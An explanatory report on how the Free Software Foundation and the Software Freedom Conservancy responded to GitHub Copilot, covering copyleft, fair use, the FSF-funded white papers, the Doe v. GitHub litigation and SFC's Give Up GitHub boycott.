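# How the Free Software Foundation and the Software Freedom Conservancy responded to GitHub Copilot

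## Copilot, copyleft and the two organisations

GitHub Copilot is an AI programming assistant that GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, announced in June 2021 and began to sell a year later. GitHub and its partner OpenAI built it from source code published on GitHub, much of it under licences that set conditions on reuse. Two American charities that defend those licences objected. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) paid for white papers on the legal and ethical problems. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) questioned GitHub and later urged developers to leave the site. Bradley M. Kuhn (spelled Kühn on SFC's recent pages) wrote most of SFC's material on the subject. A group of anonymous programmers also sued, and in September 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled on part of their case.

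### What Copilot was

Copilot began as an add-on for a code editor. A programmer typed a comment or the opening of a function, and Copilot proposed the code that might come next, which GitHub (2021) described as "whole lines or entire functions". The suggestions came from OpenAI's Codex model, which ran on GitHub's servers. (OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for a tool that drafts code autonomously.) Visual Studio Magazine (2021) reported that a small group of testers had the add-on at launch, and that GitHub planned a paid product if the trial went well. A year later GitHub (2022) opened it to all developers at $10 a month or $100 a year, free for verified students and for maintainers of popular open source projects.

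Judge Eric Miller's opinion in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) describes how Copilot works, drawing on the plaintiffs' complaint. During training, the model learns statistical patterns in existing code. Given a prompt, it produces the completion that those patterns make most likely. The training material consisted of billions of lines, including every available public repository on GitHub (a repository is the folder that holds a project's files and their history). Anyone could read this public code, but most of it was still under copyright. Much of it came with the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who passes on a copy or a changed version to pass on the same freedoms. Kühn reports in *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (2022) that GitHub admitted the system had processed a copy of the GPL more than 700,000 times in training.

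Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive at the time, stated the company's legal position on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Posting as natfriedman, he wrote that "training ML systems on public data is fair use" and that "the output belongs to the operator, just like with a compiler". He supported the first claim with a link to a paper that OpenAI had submitted to the US Patent and Trademark Office, and the second only with the comparison to a compiler. Copilot launched on 29 June 2021 and SFC was asking him privately about both claims before the end of the month, so he must have posted within a day or so of the announcement.

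The comparison with a compiler helps GitHub only if Copilot is translating the user's prompt. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run, and the result belongs to the programmer because the original did. One reader replied to Friedman that nobody escapes the GPL by compiling the Linux kernel, which is GPL software. If Copilot is better described as translating its training data, the comparison helps the people who wrote that data.

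### Free software, copyleft and fair use

Both organisations use "free" in "free software" to describe what users may do with a program, not its price. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the text that programmers write. A program is nonfree, or proprietary, if its users lack any of these freedoms. The term "open source" covers nearly all the same programs but reflects a different philosophy. SFC uses the umbrella term "free and open source software", or FOSS.

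An author who gives up copyright in a program cannot keep it free, because the next person may improve it and sell the result as a proprietary product. Copyleft is meant to prevent this. As the GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains, the author first claims copyright and then grants everyone the right to use, change and redistribute the code, on condition that the same terms go with every copy and every modified version. The GPL is the main licence of this kind. A variant for programs that run on servers, the Affero GPL (AGPL), requires anyone who offers a modified version to the public as a service to release its source. Many free licences are not copyleft and allow reuse in proprietary products. They usually require attribution, which Miller describes as including a copy of the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice, in any copy or derivative of the code.

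A copyright licence is a permission with conditions, and the conditions have no force where nobody needs permission. This is why fair use is so important in the Copilot dispute. Fair use is the rule in US law that some uses of a copyrighted work are not infringement even without the owner's consent. It is set out in section 107 of the copyright statute (available on govinfo, the federal government's publications site). A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Kühn stressed that fair use is an affirmative defence, meaning that a copyright holder sues first and the accused party then has to show that the factors favour it. Friedman's remark was therefore a prediction of how a court would rule, made before any court had the case.

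Version 2 of the GPL attaches conditions to any "work based on the Program", so the licence's reach depends on what that phrase covers. Version 3 of the GNU Project's *GNU General Public License* defines it more fully. To modify a work is to copy from or adapt all or part of it "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", and the result is a work "based on" the earlier one. (Exact copies fall outside this definition, but the licence covers them separately.) This wording leaves the hard cases to copyright law, so nobody can tell from the licence alone whether a trained model is a work based on the code used to train it.

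Suppose a programmer at a company that sells proprietary software types a comment asking for a function that sorts a particular kind of table. Copilot supplies thirty lines that match a function in a GPL program, without the author's name, the copyright notice or the licence. She pastes them in and the company ships the product. If she had found the function in its own repository, she would have seen the licence and could have complied with it or written something else. Without the licence, she does not know that she had a choice, the company may be infringing, and its customers get none of the freedoms that the author meant them to have. Kühn wrote that by February 2022 users had already got Copilot to produce a substantial amount of distinctive GPL code and then to suggest a licence for it that was not copyleft.

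### Four questions

The example raises four questions, about training, the model, the output and justice, and answering one does not settle the others.

**Training.** To build Copilot, GitHub and OpenAI had to copy the sorting function into a training set. Friedman said they could do so without the author's permission. The Open Source Initiative's *What does Copilot Mean for Open Source?* reported a consensus among the legal experts it had considered that a breach of US copyright law was unlikely. Kühn, however, could find no notable American case that had directly addressed the question. Judges have since begun to rule on it in disputes over other kinds of writing, but they have disagreed. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* covers a request by thirteen authors to appeal a decision that Meta's training on their work was fair use. They told the judge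 that rulings on the question had already diverged.

Friedman's two claims did not address whether the finished model is itself a work based on the programs in the training set. One of his readers explained why a general statement about machine learning could not settle this. A simple method called k-nearest neighbours makes predictions by looking up the most similar past examples, and its "model" is a complete copy of the data. If training on public data were always fair use, whatever the method, the label "machine learning" would excuse plain copying. Another reader answered that a neural network keeps no such copy, since training mangles the data into numerical weights. Both points are right as far as they go, so the answer depends on how much of the original code a particular model retains, which outsiders could not inspect.

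Even if the GPL covered the model, GitHub would not automatically be in breach, because the licence's copyleft terms apply when someone distributes a program, and GitHub kept the model on its own servers. The AGPL was written for such services, which is presumably why Donald Robertson of the FSF listed AGPL infringement as a separate topic in *FSF-funded call for white papers on philosophical and legal questions around Copilot* (2021). He also asked whether a trained model is more like a compiled version of its training data or more like source code, since users can modify the model by training it further.

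Even if training Copilot was lawful, the thirty lines it suggested may infringe the copyright in the GPL program when the programmer ships them, because a court looks at each use separately. Much depends on how often Copilot repeats its sources. A reader in the thread under Friedman's comment quoted GitHub's figure that about 0.1% of the time, a suggestion might contain snippets that matched the training set word for word. At that rate, a programmer who takes fifty suggestions a day would meet such a snippet about once every twenty working days. The same reader objected that the count misses copied code in which only the names of variables have changed. Another replied that simple functions tend to look alike, so a match does not prove copying. That is a fair point about a five-line function, but a poor defence of thirty distinctive lines. *Doe v. GitHub* dealt with a narrower complaint,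 that Copilot's output left out the authors' names, notices and licence terms, contrary to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).

The Open Source Initiative was optimistic about Copilot's legality, but held that knowing what is legal was not enough. It said that developers who let GitHub host their code had not thereby asked to see it "laundered and reprocessed" in an editor. The FSF went further and treated part of the matter as already settled. Robertson called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust" for two reasons that have nothing to do with copyright, so no ruling on fair use could answer them. Copilot required nonfree software, namely Microsoft's Visual Studio or parts of Visual Studio Code. It was also what the FSF calls Service as a Software Substitute, a remote service that does computing users could do with their own copy of a program, so that they lose control of that computing.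 Robertson left open whether it is fair for a proprietary company to build a service on free software developers' work.

### What the FSF and SFC do

The FSF publishes the GPL and related licences, sponsors the GNU operating system and campaigns for the freedom of computer users. Visual Studio Magazine's *FSF Calls for Papers on 'Unacceptable and Unjust' GitHub Copilot* mentions its opposition to software patents and to digital restrictions on copying, and describes its position on free software as hard and strict. The FSF also collects copyright assignments from contributors to GNU programs, so it owns copylefted code as well as being the author of the licence.

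SFC's work is more practical. The Software Freedom Law Center, a law firm for free software projects, announced SFC's launch in 2006. SFC was planned as a "fiscal sponsor", a single charity that would take over the paperwork for many projects, file one tax return for all of them and shield individual developers from liability. In *What We Do*, SFC now counts dozens of member projects and describes GPL enforcement as a central part of its work. Its compliance page lists efforts on behalf of BusyBox, Samba, Wine and others, and mentions a court case against the television maker Vizio. SFC also does this work for Git, the version-control program on which GitHub is built. The FSF and SFC had also worked together on enforcement, and jointly drafted the Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement.

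Kuhn has worked for both organisations. According to biographies on his own site and the Free Software Foundation's, he was the FSF's executive director from 2001 to 2005. His older résumé lists him as assistant to the president during 2000, vice president from January 2001, and executive director only from March 2002 to March 2005. The résumé is the better guide because it dates each post to the month; the biographies seem to count his time as vice president as part of the later job. As director he made the FSF's GPL enforcement a separate department, and by his count the number of cases closed each year rose from a few to about thirty. According to his biography, he also invented the Affero GPL. He volunteered for SFC from 2006, ran it from 2010 to 2014 and is now its policy fellow.

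Kühn also sat on the FSF's board from March 2010 until October 2019. In a note added in 2023 to *On the Controversial Events Regarding the Free Software Foundation* (2019), he wrote that, contrary to some reports, he had not resigned; the FSF's voting members had removed him from all his roles by a single vote. He said the main reason was a disagreement over the terms on which the founder, Richard Stallman, might return to the board after his public statements about a sexual assault case. Kühn concedes that this is one side of the story. But the quarrel was about leadership, and in the original post he denied that the two organisations disagreed substantively about software freedom.

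### Timeline

Kühn had warned in February 2022 that a general release of Copilot would call for an urgent response. GitHub put it on sale that June, and nine days later *Give Up GitHub* (Kühn and Gingerich, 2022) launched SFC's boycott. The first lawsuit came in November, when *We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (Butterick, 2022) announced a class action on behalf of possibly millions of GitHub users. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm (2022), which had filed the class action with Butterick, reported a second suit a week later for two more plaintiffs.

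| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2021 | GitHub announces Copilot as a technical preview | GitHub |
| 28 July 2021 | The FSF calls for white papers | Robertson |
| November 2021 | Thomas Dohmke replaces Friedman as GitHub's chief executive | Kühn |
| 3 February 2022 | SFC announces a committee of experts on AI-assisted programming | Kühn |
| 24 February 2022 | The FSF publishes the white papers | Robertson |
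| 21 June 2022 | GitHub puts Copilot on sale to all developers | GitHub |
| 30 June 2022 | SFC launches Give Up GitHub | Kühn and Gingerich |
| 3 November 2022 | Programmers file the first class action against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI | Butterick |
| 10 November 2022 | Two more plaintiffs file a second suit | Joseph Saveri Law Firm |
| 11 February 2026 | The Ninth Circuit hears argument in *Doe v. GitHub* | Miller |
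| 16 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit affirms the dismissal of the DMCA claim | Miller |

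## The papers the FSF paid for

The FSF had already condemned Copilot when it called for papers on 28 July 2021, a month after the launch. In the call, Robertson described two objections as "settled questions": using Copilot meant running nonfree Microsoft software, and Copilot was Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS).

The SaaSS objection applies only to online services that replace software a user could run alone. This excludes mail servers, because two people who exchange messages need some computer between them. The objection does apply to Copilot, since a programmer with her own copy of the model could complete a half-written function on her own machine. Because GitHub kept the model on its servers, she could not inspect it, correct it, or keep using an old version after GitHub changed it.

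Both objections would have remained even if GitHub had got written permission from every author whose code it used, because programmers would still have needed the nonfree editor and the remote server. If the model had been free and had run on the user's own computer, neither objection would have applied, even if its makers had trained it on code they had no right to copy.

The FSF already urged developers not to host their code on GitHub. Robertson acknowledged that many hosted it there anyway, and that other people often uploaded copies of projects whose developers had avoided the site. A developer who had followed the FSF's advice could therefore still have code in Copilot's training set.

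### The call for papers

Robertson listed nine questions. He asked whether training on public repositories was infringement or fair use, and how likely Copilot's output was to give GPL authors a valid claim. He also asked how developers could protect their code, how an author could discover a violation, and whether Copilot users had any way to comply with licences like the GPL. Other questions covered the AGPL, whether a model is compiled or source code, and who, if anyone, held the copyright in the model. Finally, he asked whether groups like the FSF should argue for changes in copyright law.

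Authors had 26 days to submit papers of at most 3,000 words. They removed their names from the copy that went to reviewers. The FSF offered $500 for each paper it published and said it would consider paying for further research. Howard, a programmer, wrote his paper in five days after an FSF employee encouraged him to take part. He called it subpar and did not blame the FSF for rejecting it.

The FSF received twenty-two papers and chose five, which cost $2,500 in total at the advertised rate. Kuhn's essay was one of the five, and academics wrote the other four. Topham (2022), in *Publication of the FSF-funded white papers on questions around Copilot*, explained that the FSF had not ranked the papers, might not agree with them and would not summarise them. The FSF wanted to hear from the community before saying more about its own developing positions, and it scheduled two online discussions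 for that March.

### Whether the copying was lawful

The fullest legal analysis was *Copyright Implications of the Use of Code Repositories*, by John Rothchild, who taught copyright law at Wayne State University, and Daniel Rothchild, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley. They concluded that neither GitHub nor the programmers who used Copilot were likely to be infringing copyright.

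The Rothchilds began with GitHub's terms of service. Anyone who uploads code agrees that GitHub may copy it, show it to other users and analyse it on its servers to provide "the Service", a term that covers everything GitHub offers. If that includes Copilot, authors had already given permission and GitHub would not need to rely on fair use. The Rothchilds saw a weakness in this argument, because before Copilot users would have taken "analyse" to mean tasks such as building a search index, and "show" to mean displaying a repository to a visitor. Courts disagree about whether a licence covers uses that only later technology made possible. Some allow only the uses that clearly fall within its words, while others allow any use that its words can reasonably cover.

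Fitzpatrick, in *On the Nature of AI Code Copilots*, quoted a part of the same terms that the Rothchilds did not discuss, which says that GitHub gets no right to sell users' content or to use it outside the provision of the service. Fitzpatrick, a doctoral candidate at Western Sydney University, thought that a commercial add-on for a code editor had almost nothing to do with hosting code. This is a good objection, though the broad definition of "the Service" gives GitHub an answer. The copies that Robertson mentioned are a harder problem. Someone who uploads another person's GPL program cannot grant GitHub more rights than the GPL gave the uploader. The Rothchilds assumed that users generally own what they upload, so their argument from the terms covers only part of the training set.

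If the terms did not authorise the copying, GitHub would have to rely on fair use. The Rothchilds took the four factors in turn.

**Purpose and character.** A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning that it has a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. A programmer writes a sorting function to sort lists, but GitHub copied such functions to teach a model how to write code. The Rothchilds compared GitHub's copying to that of a plagiarism-detection service that kept students' essays in its database. An appeals court had found the service's use highly transformative because the company wanted the essays for comparison, not for their content. The Rothchilds expected GitHub's new purpose to outweigh its commercial motive.

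The nature of the copied work seldom matters much in fair use cases, but it had helped defendants in cases about software. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that Google could copy the names of Java's functions into Android, partly because this let programmers apply skills they already had. An earlier court had let a games company copy Sega's code to learn how to make compatible games. Copilot, too, was meant to help people write new programs.

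GitHub presumably copied whole repositories for training. The Rothchilds thought the purpose justified copying that amount, since models of this kind improve with more data. For Copilot's output, they relied on GitHub's 0.1% figure for word-for-word matches. A court might consider so little copying too trivial to support a claim.

**Effect on the market.** A tool that generates code does not compete with a program that sorts lists. Courts generally count an author's lost licence fees only where a market for them exists or is likely to develop, and the Rothchilds saw no such market for training data or short snippets. This factor also fits copyleft authors badly, because it measures lost income, and they ask others to pass on the same freedoms in return for the code.

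The case for training is stronger than the case for output, because Copilot sometimes gave programmers other people's code, while the plagiarism service did not give students passages to paste into new essays. In the earlier example of thirty lines from a GPL program, the function does the same job in the new product as in the old one, so the argument from a different purpose is much weaker. The Rothchilds answered that short snippets were unlikely to replace the repositories they came from. They added that where Copilot's code merely resembles an existing program, courts will usually find that the two share ideas, which copyright does not protect.

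They acknowledged that the figure measures how often Copilot copied but not how much it copied each time, so a few of the matches could have been long. GitHub had also left out near-copies with renamed variables and matches that it considered unimportant. They wrote that more such copying would weaken the case for fair use. Their conclusion about Copilot's output therefore depended on a figure that GitHub had produced and nobody outside the company could check.

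Fitzpatrick reached the opposite conclusion. He cited the programmer Armin Ronacher, who had found Copilot reproducing a well-known piece of code with the wrong licence attached. Fitzpatrick argued that fair use mainly protects research and that Copilot, as a commercial product, therefore breached both copyleft and proprietary licences. The example is evidence of copying, but his treatment of fair use is incomplete because he considered only the commercial motive. The Rothchilds cite Supreme Court authority that a transformative purpose matters more.

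The Rothchilds wrote that their analysis "does not absolve GitHub of wrongdoing". They left open whether Copilot broke free software licences in ways that did not infringe copyright, and whether it violated authors' moral rights. They also did not discuss the DMCA, the subject of the appeal in *Doe v. GitHub*.

### Compiled program or source code

Fitzpatrick also took up Robertson's question about what kind of thing a model is. The answer would matter if a court held that the GPL covers models, because anyone who distributes a compiled GPL program must also provide its source code. If a model is a compiled version of its training data, a company that distributed the model might have to release the data too. If the model is itself source code, releasing it could be enough.

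He decided that a model is much closer to source code. His main argument was that Copilot was a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 with extra training on code, and specialists regard such a version as the same model, just as the search program grep is still grep whether someone compiles it for an Intel or an ARM processor. The comparison shows that a program can keep its name when its form changes, which doesn't establish that a model resembles source code.

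Another of his comparisons supports the view he was rejecting, that training data is like source code and the model is like an executable. He wrote that changing the training data changes the model but not the learning algorithm, just as changing source code changes the executable file but not the compiler. Robertson had suggested a better argument for Fitzpatrick's side when he noted that users can modify a model by training it further. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes. By that definition, a model is partly source code, since further training is often the practical way to change it, but removing one author's code from it would probably require the original data.

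### The science of closed models

In *Interpreting docstrings without using common sense*, Abramson and Emami (2021), a philosopher at Dalhousie University and a computer scientist at Brock University, argued that secrecy had made Copilot worse as science and as a product. They hardly touched on the law. GitHub advertised Copilot as a "pair programmer", after the practice of two people working on one program together. A good human partner notices hidden problems and questions assumptions, but Copilot continued whatever the programmer had started and could not explain why. When asked in one test for code that would optionally compress a file, it wrote code that always compressed the file.

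Abramson and Emami preferred tools that look up existing examples and show where they came from, because users learn more from them. Microsoft already had one, called API Usage Examples, which gave programmers real code with a link to its source. They did not mention that this approach also helps with copyleft, since a link to the source can lead to the licence. That would have partly answered Robertson's question about how Copilot's users could comply.

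The paper's experiments tested common sense in ordinary language, using pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, Frank is upset with Tom because the toaster that either Frank or Tom "had bought from him didn't work". Only the version in which Frank bought the toaster makes sense. To score a sentence, Abramson and Emami hid each word in turn and added up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the hidden words. The sensible sentence should get the higher total.

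With this method, ALBERT, a freely available model far smaller than GPT-3, chose correctly in 76.71% of cases on a large test set called Winogrande. This was better than the result reported for GPT-3 when it was given no examples. ALBERT scored 81.05% on the older Winograd set. GPT-3 had scored higher on that set, but OpenAI had acknowledged that some of the test sentences were in GPT-3's training data.

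Abramson and Emami therefore hoped that small free models would make better programming partners than ever-larger closed ones. That was a poor forecast. Large models of the GPT type came to dominate programming assistance, and sentences about toasters were a poor guide to how well a model writes code. Their complaint about access was sounder, because outside researchers could not study the model's failures properly without having the model. The Rothchilds could not check GitHub's 0.1% figure for the same reason.

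### Collective claims

Robertson had also asked whether Copilot might be unfair even if it was legal. Seddon approached this question as a moral philosopher in *Copilot, Copying, Commons, Community, Culture*. He observed that Copilot's suggestions could only occasionally be traced to particular people, so if it wronged anyone, it wronged them mostly as participants in a shared activity. Intellectual property law has trouble with such claims because it centers on individual authors with original works.

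Indigenous peoples have faced the same difficulty when companies turned their knowledge of medicinal plants, or their art, into products. The World Intellectual Property Organization has spent years trying to agree on whether these peoples should own that knowledge or receive compensation for its use. Seddon knew the comparison was imperfect, because traditional knowledge is usually too old for copyright or patents, while almost all the code on GitHub has an owner.

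Seddon argued that people who publish code for everyone's benefit may reasonably resent seeing it make a powerful company stronger. Knowledge can be shared without loss, so GitHub could reply that it had left all the code available under the same licences, but in Seddon's view economic strength is relative.

Seddon warned against creating a new collective right for programmers. He argued that nobody could say whether the community meant people with GitHub accounts, people who had reported a bug, or anyone who had once taken a programming course. The right would also add another layer of ownership to software that its authors had meant to share. Unlike copyright, it might never expire, and any success by programmers would encourage similar claims elsewhere and shrink the public domain. His caution is useful for the FSF. Copyleft depends on copyright, but stronger copyright also gives proprietary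 companies more to enforce.

### What the method could settle

The FSF got good value for the $2,500 it spent on the papers. In one, a copyright professor told the FSF's readers that copyright probably gave them no claim against Copilot. Many of its supporters would not have wanted to hear this, because the FSF's main licence works through copyright. The FSF published the opposite view alongside it, and anonymous review made it harder to favour well-known writers.

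But the authors do not respond to one another. The clause Fitzpatrick cites from the terms of service directly challenges the Rothchilds' argument, but readers have to compare the two papers to notice. More time and space would have helped the authors address each other's arguments, but not establish facts such as how often Copilot copied long passages or how much code the model retained. GitHub and OpenAI had that evidence, and none of the authors had access to it. The authors could also only predict how judges would rule. The FSF could still have said which prediction it found more convincing, but it adopted no joint position when it published the papers.

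### The FSF on machine learning since 2022

Kooyman (2022), the FSF's executive director, called the papers "a first step" in *Unjust algorithms* and wrote that the organisation was still working out how automated decision-making related to software freedom. More than two years later, the FSF's monthly newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2024), reported that the organisation was working on freedom in machine learning applications. The FSF had published a preliminary statement that October. FOSS Force quotes the statement's main test, that an application is not free unless all its training data, and the scripts for processing that data, respect the four freedoms. The FSF allowed that using some nonfree applications might still be just.

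The new test went further than the 2021 verdict, which concerned the editor and the server. Under this test, Copilot would have been nonfree even if it had run on the user's own computer inside a free editor, because users did not have its training data.

The FSF presented *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications* in 2025 at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels. In the slides, Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz, the FSF's licensing and compliance manager, described it as "a work in progress" and said that they were not machine learning experts. They held that training data should be free, but found no real equivalent of source code for the parts of an application that are not software. This is the closest the FSF has come to answering Fitzpatrick's question, and it suggests that "compiled or source?" may be the wrong question.

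In March 2026 the FSF applied its ideas to *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of Stallman in which it holds copyright. The book had turned up in the training data of the AI company Anthropic. According to Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money*, the FSF learned this from a settlement notice in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action over pirated books. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes the FSF's response, which was milder than that headline. The FSF urged Anthropic to give users the model, the complete training inputs, the training settings and the source code. It said that if it ever took part in such a lawsuit and found that someone had violated its licence, it would ask for "user freedom as compensation". The request rests on the FSF's idea of justice, but the FSF needs copyright to enforce it. Where training is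 fair use, a developer needs no licence, so the FSF has no leverage.

A month later, the FSF used much the same list against "Responsible AI" licences, which forbid particular harmful uses such as surveillance. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports that the FSF called the licences nonfree and unethical, and complained that they did not require developers to release what users need to control their computing.

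The FSF has continued to treat AI mainly as a question of control. In September 2026, California's governor asked experts to consider requiring an emergency shutoff for the most advanced AI models. Hall (2026) reports in *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* that Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager, objected to letting the companies control the switch, though not to the switch itself. He also did not trust an independent body to verify it. In November, Kooyman (2026) wrote in *The real-life risks of relying on proprietary software* about Google's announcement that schools refusing its AI would also lose Google Search. She called this a symptom of schools' dependence on proprietary software.

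Copyright has come up less often, and without a legal conclusion. O'Brien (2026), in *Aaron Swartz's legacy lives on, but who profits from it?*, contrasted the prosecution of Swartz, an activist who had downloaded millions of academic articles, with the treatment of companies that profit from collecting human knowledge. O'Brien objected to the unequal treatment but did not say whether the companies' training was lawful. FAUN.dev's *FSF talks GPL compliance and AI code at GNU Cauldron* describes a session in Porto where Siewicz and GNU developers discussed whether AI-written code has copyright protection and whether it might infringe. Robertson had asked about infringement in 2021, and it was still under discussion.

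The FSF has never published answers to its nine questions. Its criteria for machine learning were still unfinished in 2026, when the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team* page described the FSF as "currently working on" the subject. Until the criteria are finished, the directory, which is the FSF's catalogue of free programs, assesses only the software in a machine learning application, not the data or the model. The contents list of the Free Software Foundation's December *Free Software Supporter* (2026) includes neither finished criteria nor a position on whether training on GPL code is fair use.

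## SFC's questions to GitHub and the boycott

Kühn wrote most of *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* between June and August 2021, in time for the FSF's deadline. SFC published it on 3 February 2022, three weeks before the FSF published it as one of its white papers. Kühn analysed Copilot, as the other four papers did, but also told activists what to do about it.

### The essay

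Kühn saw software freedom as the goal and copyleft as only a strategy for reaching it. He imagined coding assistants whose models anyone could rebuild and retrain, with the models, their training data and all the code they produced under copyleft. He thought such assistants would do users no harm. He objected to GitHub's terms rather than to the technology.

Kühn thought the model was probably a work based on the code used to train it, which would bring it under the GPL. His evidence was that GitHub had mentioned fair use. He asked why GitHub didn't just say that the model took nothing from the original programs, if that were true. This inference is weak, because GitHub might need fair use to excuse the copies it made while assembling the training set, whatever ended up in the model, and defendants often rely on several defences at once. Kühn conceded that nobody could settle the question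 without examining the model, which he did not expect GitHub to hand over unless forced.

He had a better precedent in *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 case in which an appeals court let Google copy whole books so that people could search them and see short extracts. The equivalent for code would be a search tool that led programmers to the right repository, where they could read the licence and comply with it, whereas Copilot gave them code to put into new programs.

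Kühn held that, because fair use is a defence, GitHub had to justify itself, and he refused to make that argument for it. He also advised activists to keep their legal arguments private until there was a court case. That is sensible advice before a lawsuit, but it meant that he gave readers little of the analysis behind his position.

Copilot's users risked being sued by GPL authors, although Friedman had told them they did not have this risk. He had said that the output belonged to the operator, but he had not promised to protect users if they were sued. Kühn expected the risk to grow as Copilot improved, since a tool that can finish larger tasks may output longer pieces of someone else's program. The good tools for detecting such code were proprietary, and their main customers were companies trying to keep copylefted code out of their products. Kühn recommended that anyone worried about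 infringement avoid Copilot.

The last part of the argument addressed free software supporters who disliked strong copyright and might have welcomed a broad reading of fair use. Kühn shared their dislike, but he thought proprietary companies would exploit any concession while still fully enforcing their own copyrights. Until courts or legislators weakened copyright for everyone, he wanted activists to claim as much for copyleft as the law might allow.

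Rothchild and Rothchild had concluded that GitHub and Copilot's users were probably not infringing. The two papers differ partly because the Rothchilds predicted what a court would decide, while Kühn proposed what position activists should maintain until it did. A lawyer can expect a claim to fail and still advise a client not to give it up without getting something in return. The papers disagree more directly about Copilot's output. The Rothchilds relied on GitHub's low figure for word-for-word matches, and Kühn on an example in which Copilot had produced a long and distinctive piece of GPL code. A low average is reassuring to a typical user but doesn't address the objection of a programmer whose code was reproduced.

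The Rothchilds had not considered whether Copilot might break a free licence without infringing copyright. In *Brief update about software freedom and artificial intelligence*, a message to a Debian mailing list, Kühn (2023) argued that free licences are contracts as well as copyright permissions. SFC's case against Vizio rests on the same theory, which could help copyleft authors even if they lost on fair use. They would still have to show that GitHub had accepted the contract, and GitHub could deny this if it needed no permission to copy the code.

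### A forecast that failed

Kühn also told activists not to panic. He wrote that AI was "usually slow-moving" and seemed unlikely to replace traditional programming quickly. He did not consider the problem imminent, but he wanted work on it to begin at once.

He was wrong about the speed. By July 2026, Armin Ronacher, whose example of Copilot copying code Fitzpatrick had cited, could no longer reliably say how much of the code in many of his recent projects was written by AI. Ronacher (2026) was responding in *Codeberg Divides* to a new rule at Codeberg, a non-profit code host, against projects that consist mostly of AI-generated code. *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects* (Posch, 2026) reported the same decision for the technology site Hackaday. A host has no reason to write such a rule unless these projects are common. By then, SFC was also hearing from programmers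 whose employers had ordered them to use AI for all their work, often under threat of dismissal.

His short-term forecast, that GitHub would release Copilot to the public in 2022, was accurate.

### Three questions and a refusal

According to the essay, SFC first approached Friedman and other Microsoft and GitHub representatives in June 2021. (The boycott announcement dates the first video call to July, so SFC may have written to them before it spoke to them.) The representatives cited no legal authority. They repeated their belief that the model held no copies of the software and that users could put any licence on its output. They said they would reply to SFC's remaining questions later. Kühn and Gingerich eventually published three:

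1. What case law supported Friedman's two claims, and what was the full legal analysis behind them?
2. If GitHub could train on any code regardless of its licence, why had it used only FOSS, and not Windows or Office?
3. Which licences, and which copyright holders or repositories, were in the training set? If GitHub would not say, why not?

Kühn published his essay after six months without a reply. SFC then invited both companies to a public discussion, which they ignored. SFC sent a reminder in June 2022, and a week later GitHub replied that it would not discuss the matter in public or in private. According to SFC, GitHub said it had not answered the detailed questions because a broader conversation "seemed unlikely to alter" SFC's stance.

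GitHub had a year to explain itself to SFC, a charity that represents many FOSS projects, and decided not to. SFC drew a conclusion from each unanswered question, although GitHub's refusal does not show that it had no answers.

From the first, SFC concluded that GitHub stood by Friedman's claims and would not justify them. GitHub had never withdrawn the claims, though Friedman had offered some support for them by linking to OpenAI's paper on fair use. A company that expects a lawsuit also has an ordinary reason to keep its legal analysis private, and Kühn had advised activists to do the same.

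SFC took the silence about Windows and Office to mean that Microsoft valued its own code more than other people's. SFC's wording of the question was slightly wrong, because GitHub said it had trained on *public* code, and Kühn recognised in the essay that some public code is not FOSS. Microsoft could have replied that Windows source code is a trade secret, which is separate from copyright. But that reply would have been awkward, because training on Windows endangers the secret only if Copilot can reproduce its training data, and GitHub had told SFC that the model contained no copies.

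SFC guessed that GitHub had kept poor records of the training set and did not know whose code it had used, but admitted that this was speculation. GitHub had counted the copies of the GPL in the training data, which is evidence against SFC's guess because someone must have searched the data to count them. GitHub may have preferred not to publish a list of people who might sue.

### Give Up GitHub

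SFC launched the boycott soon after Copilot went on sale, which Kühn had written in his essay would call for an urgent response. Kühn and Gingerich wrote that SFC had until then given Copilot low priority because it looked more like a research prototype than a product.

SFC had been considering a boycott for a while, and Copilot explains its timing better than the decision itself. GitHub's own software is proprietary, although Git was designed so that developers would not need a central site. Kühn and Gingerich compared GitHub to SourceForge, once the most popular host for free software, which made its own code proprietary in 2001. They also objected to GitHub's contract with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, and to GitHub executives' long record of criticising copyleft.

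SFC ended all its own use of GitHub, where it had kept copies of repositories it hosted elsewhere. It did not require existing member projects to move, but offered help to any that wanted to. New projects could join SFC only if they had a long-term plan to leave GitHub. SFC asked everyone else to leave as soon as they could, starting with project leaders, hiring managers and developers with secure jobs, because newcomers looking for work often have to be on GitHub. For projects that felt unable to leave, it supplied a notice to put in the README file, the first page visitors to a repository see.

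### Who left, and why

WP Tavern's *Software Freedom Conservancy Calls for GitHub Boycott* described the first response to the boycott as tepid. It listed Git, Homebrew, BusyBox and OpenWrt among SFC's members, and the departure of any of these would have helped publicize the campaign. Kühn and Gingerich's campaign page, which SFC updated in 2026, names no member project that has left. On the forum of OpenWrt, which makes router software, a user opened the thread *Move away from GitHub* by citing the campaign and noting that earlier discussions had not led to a move.

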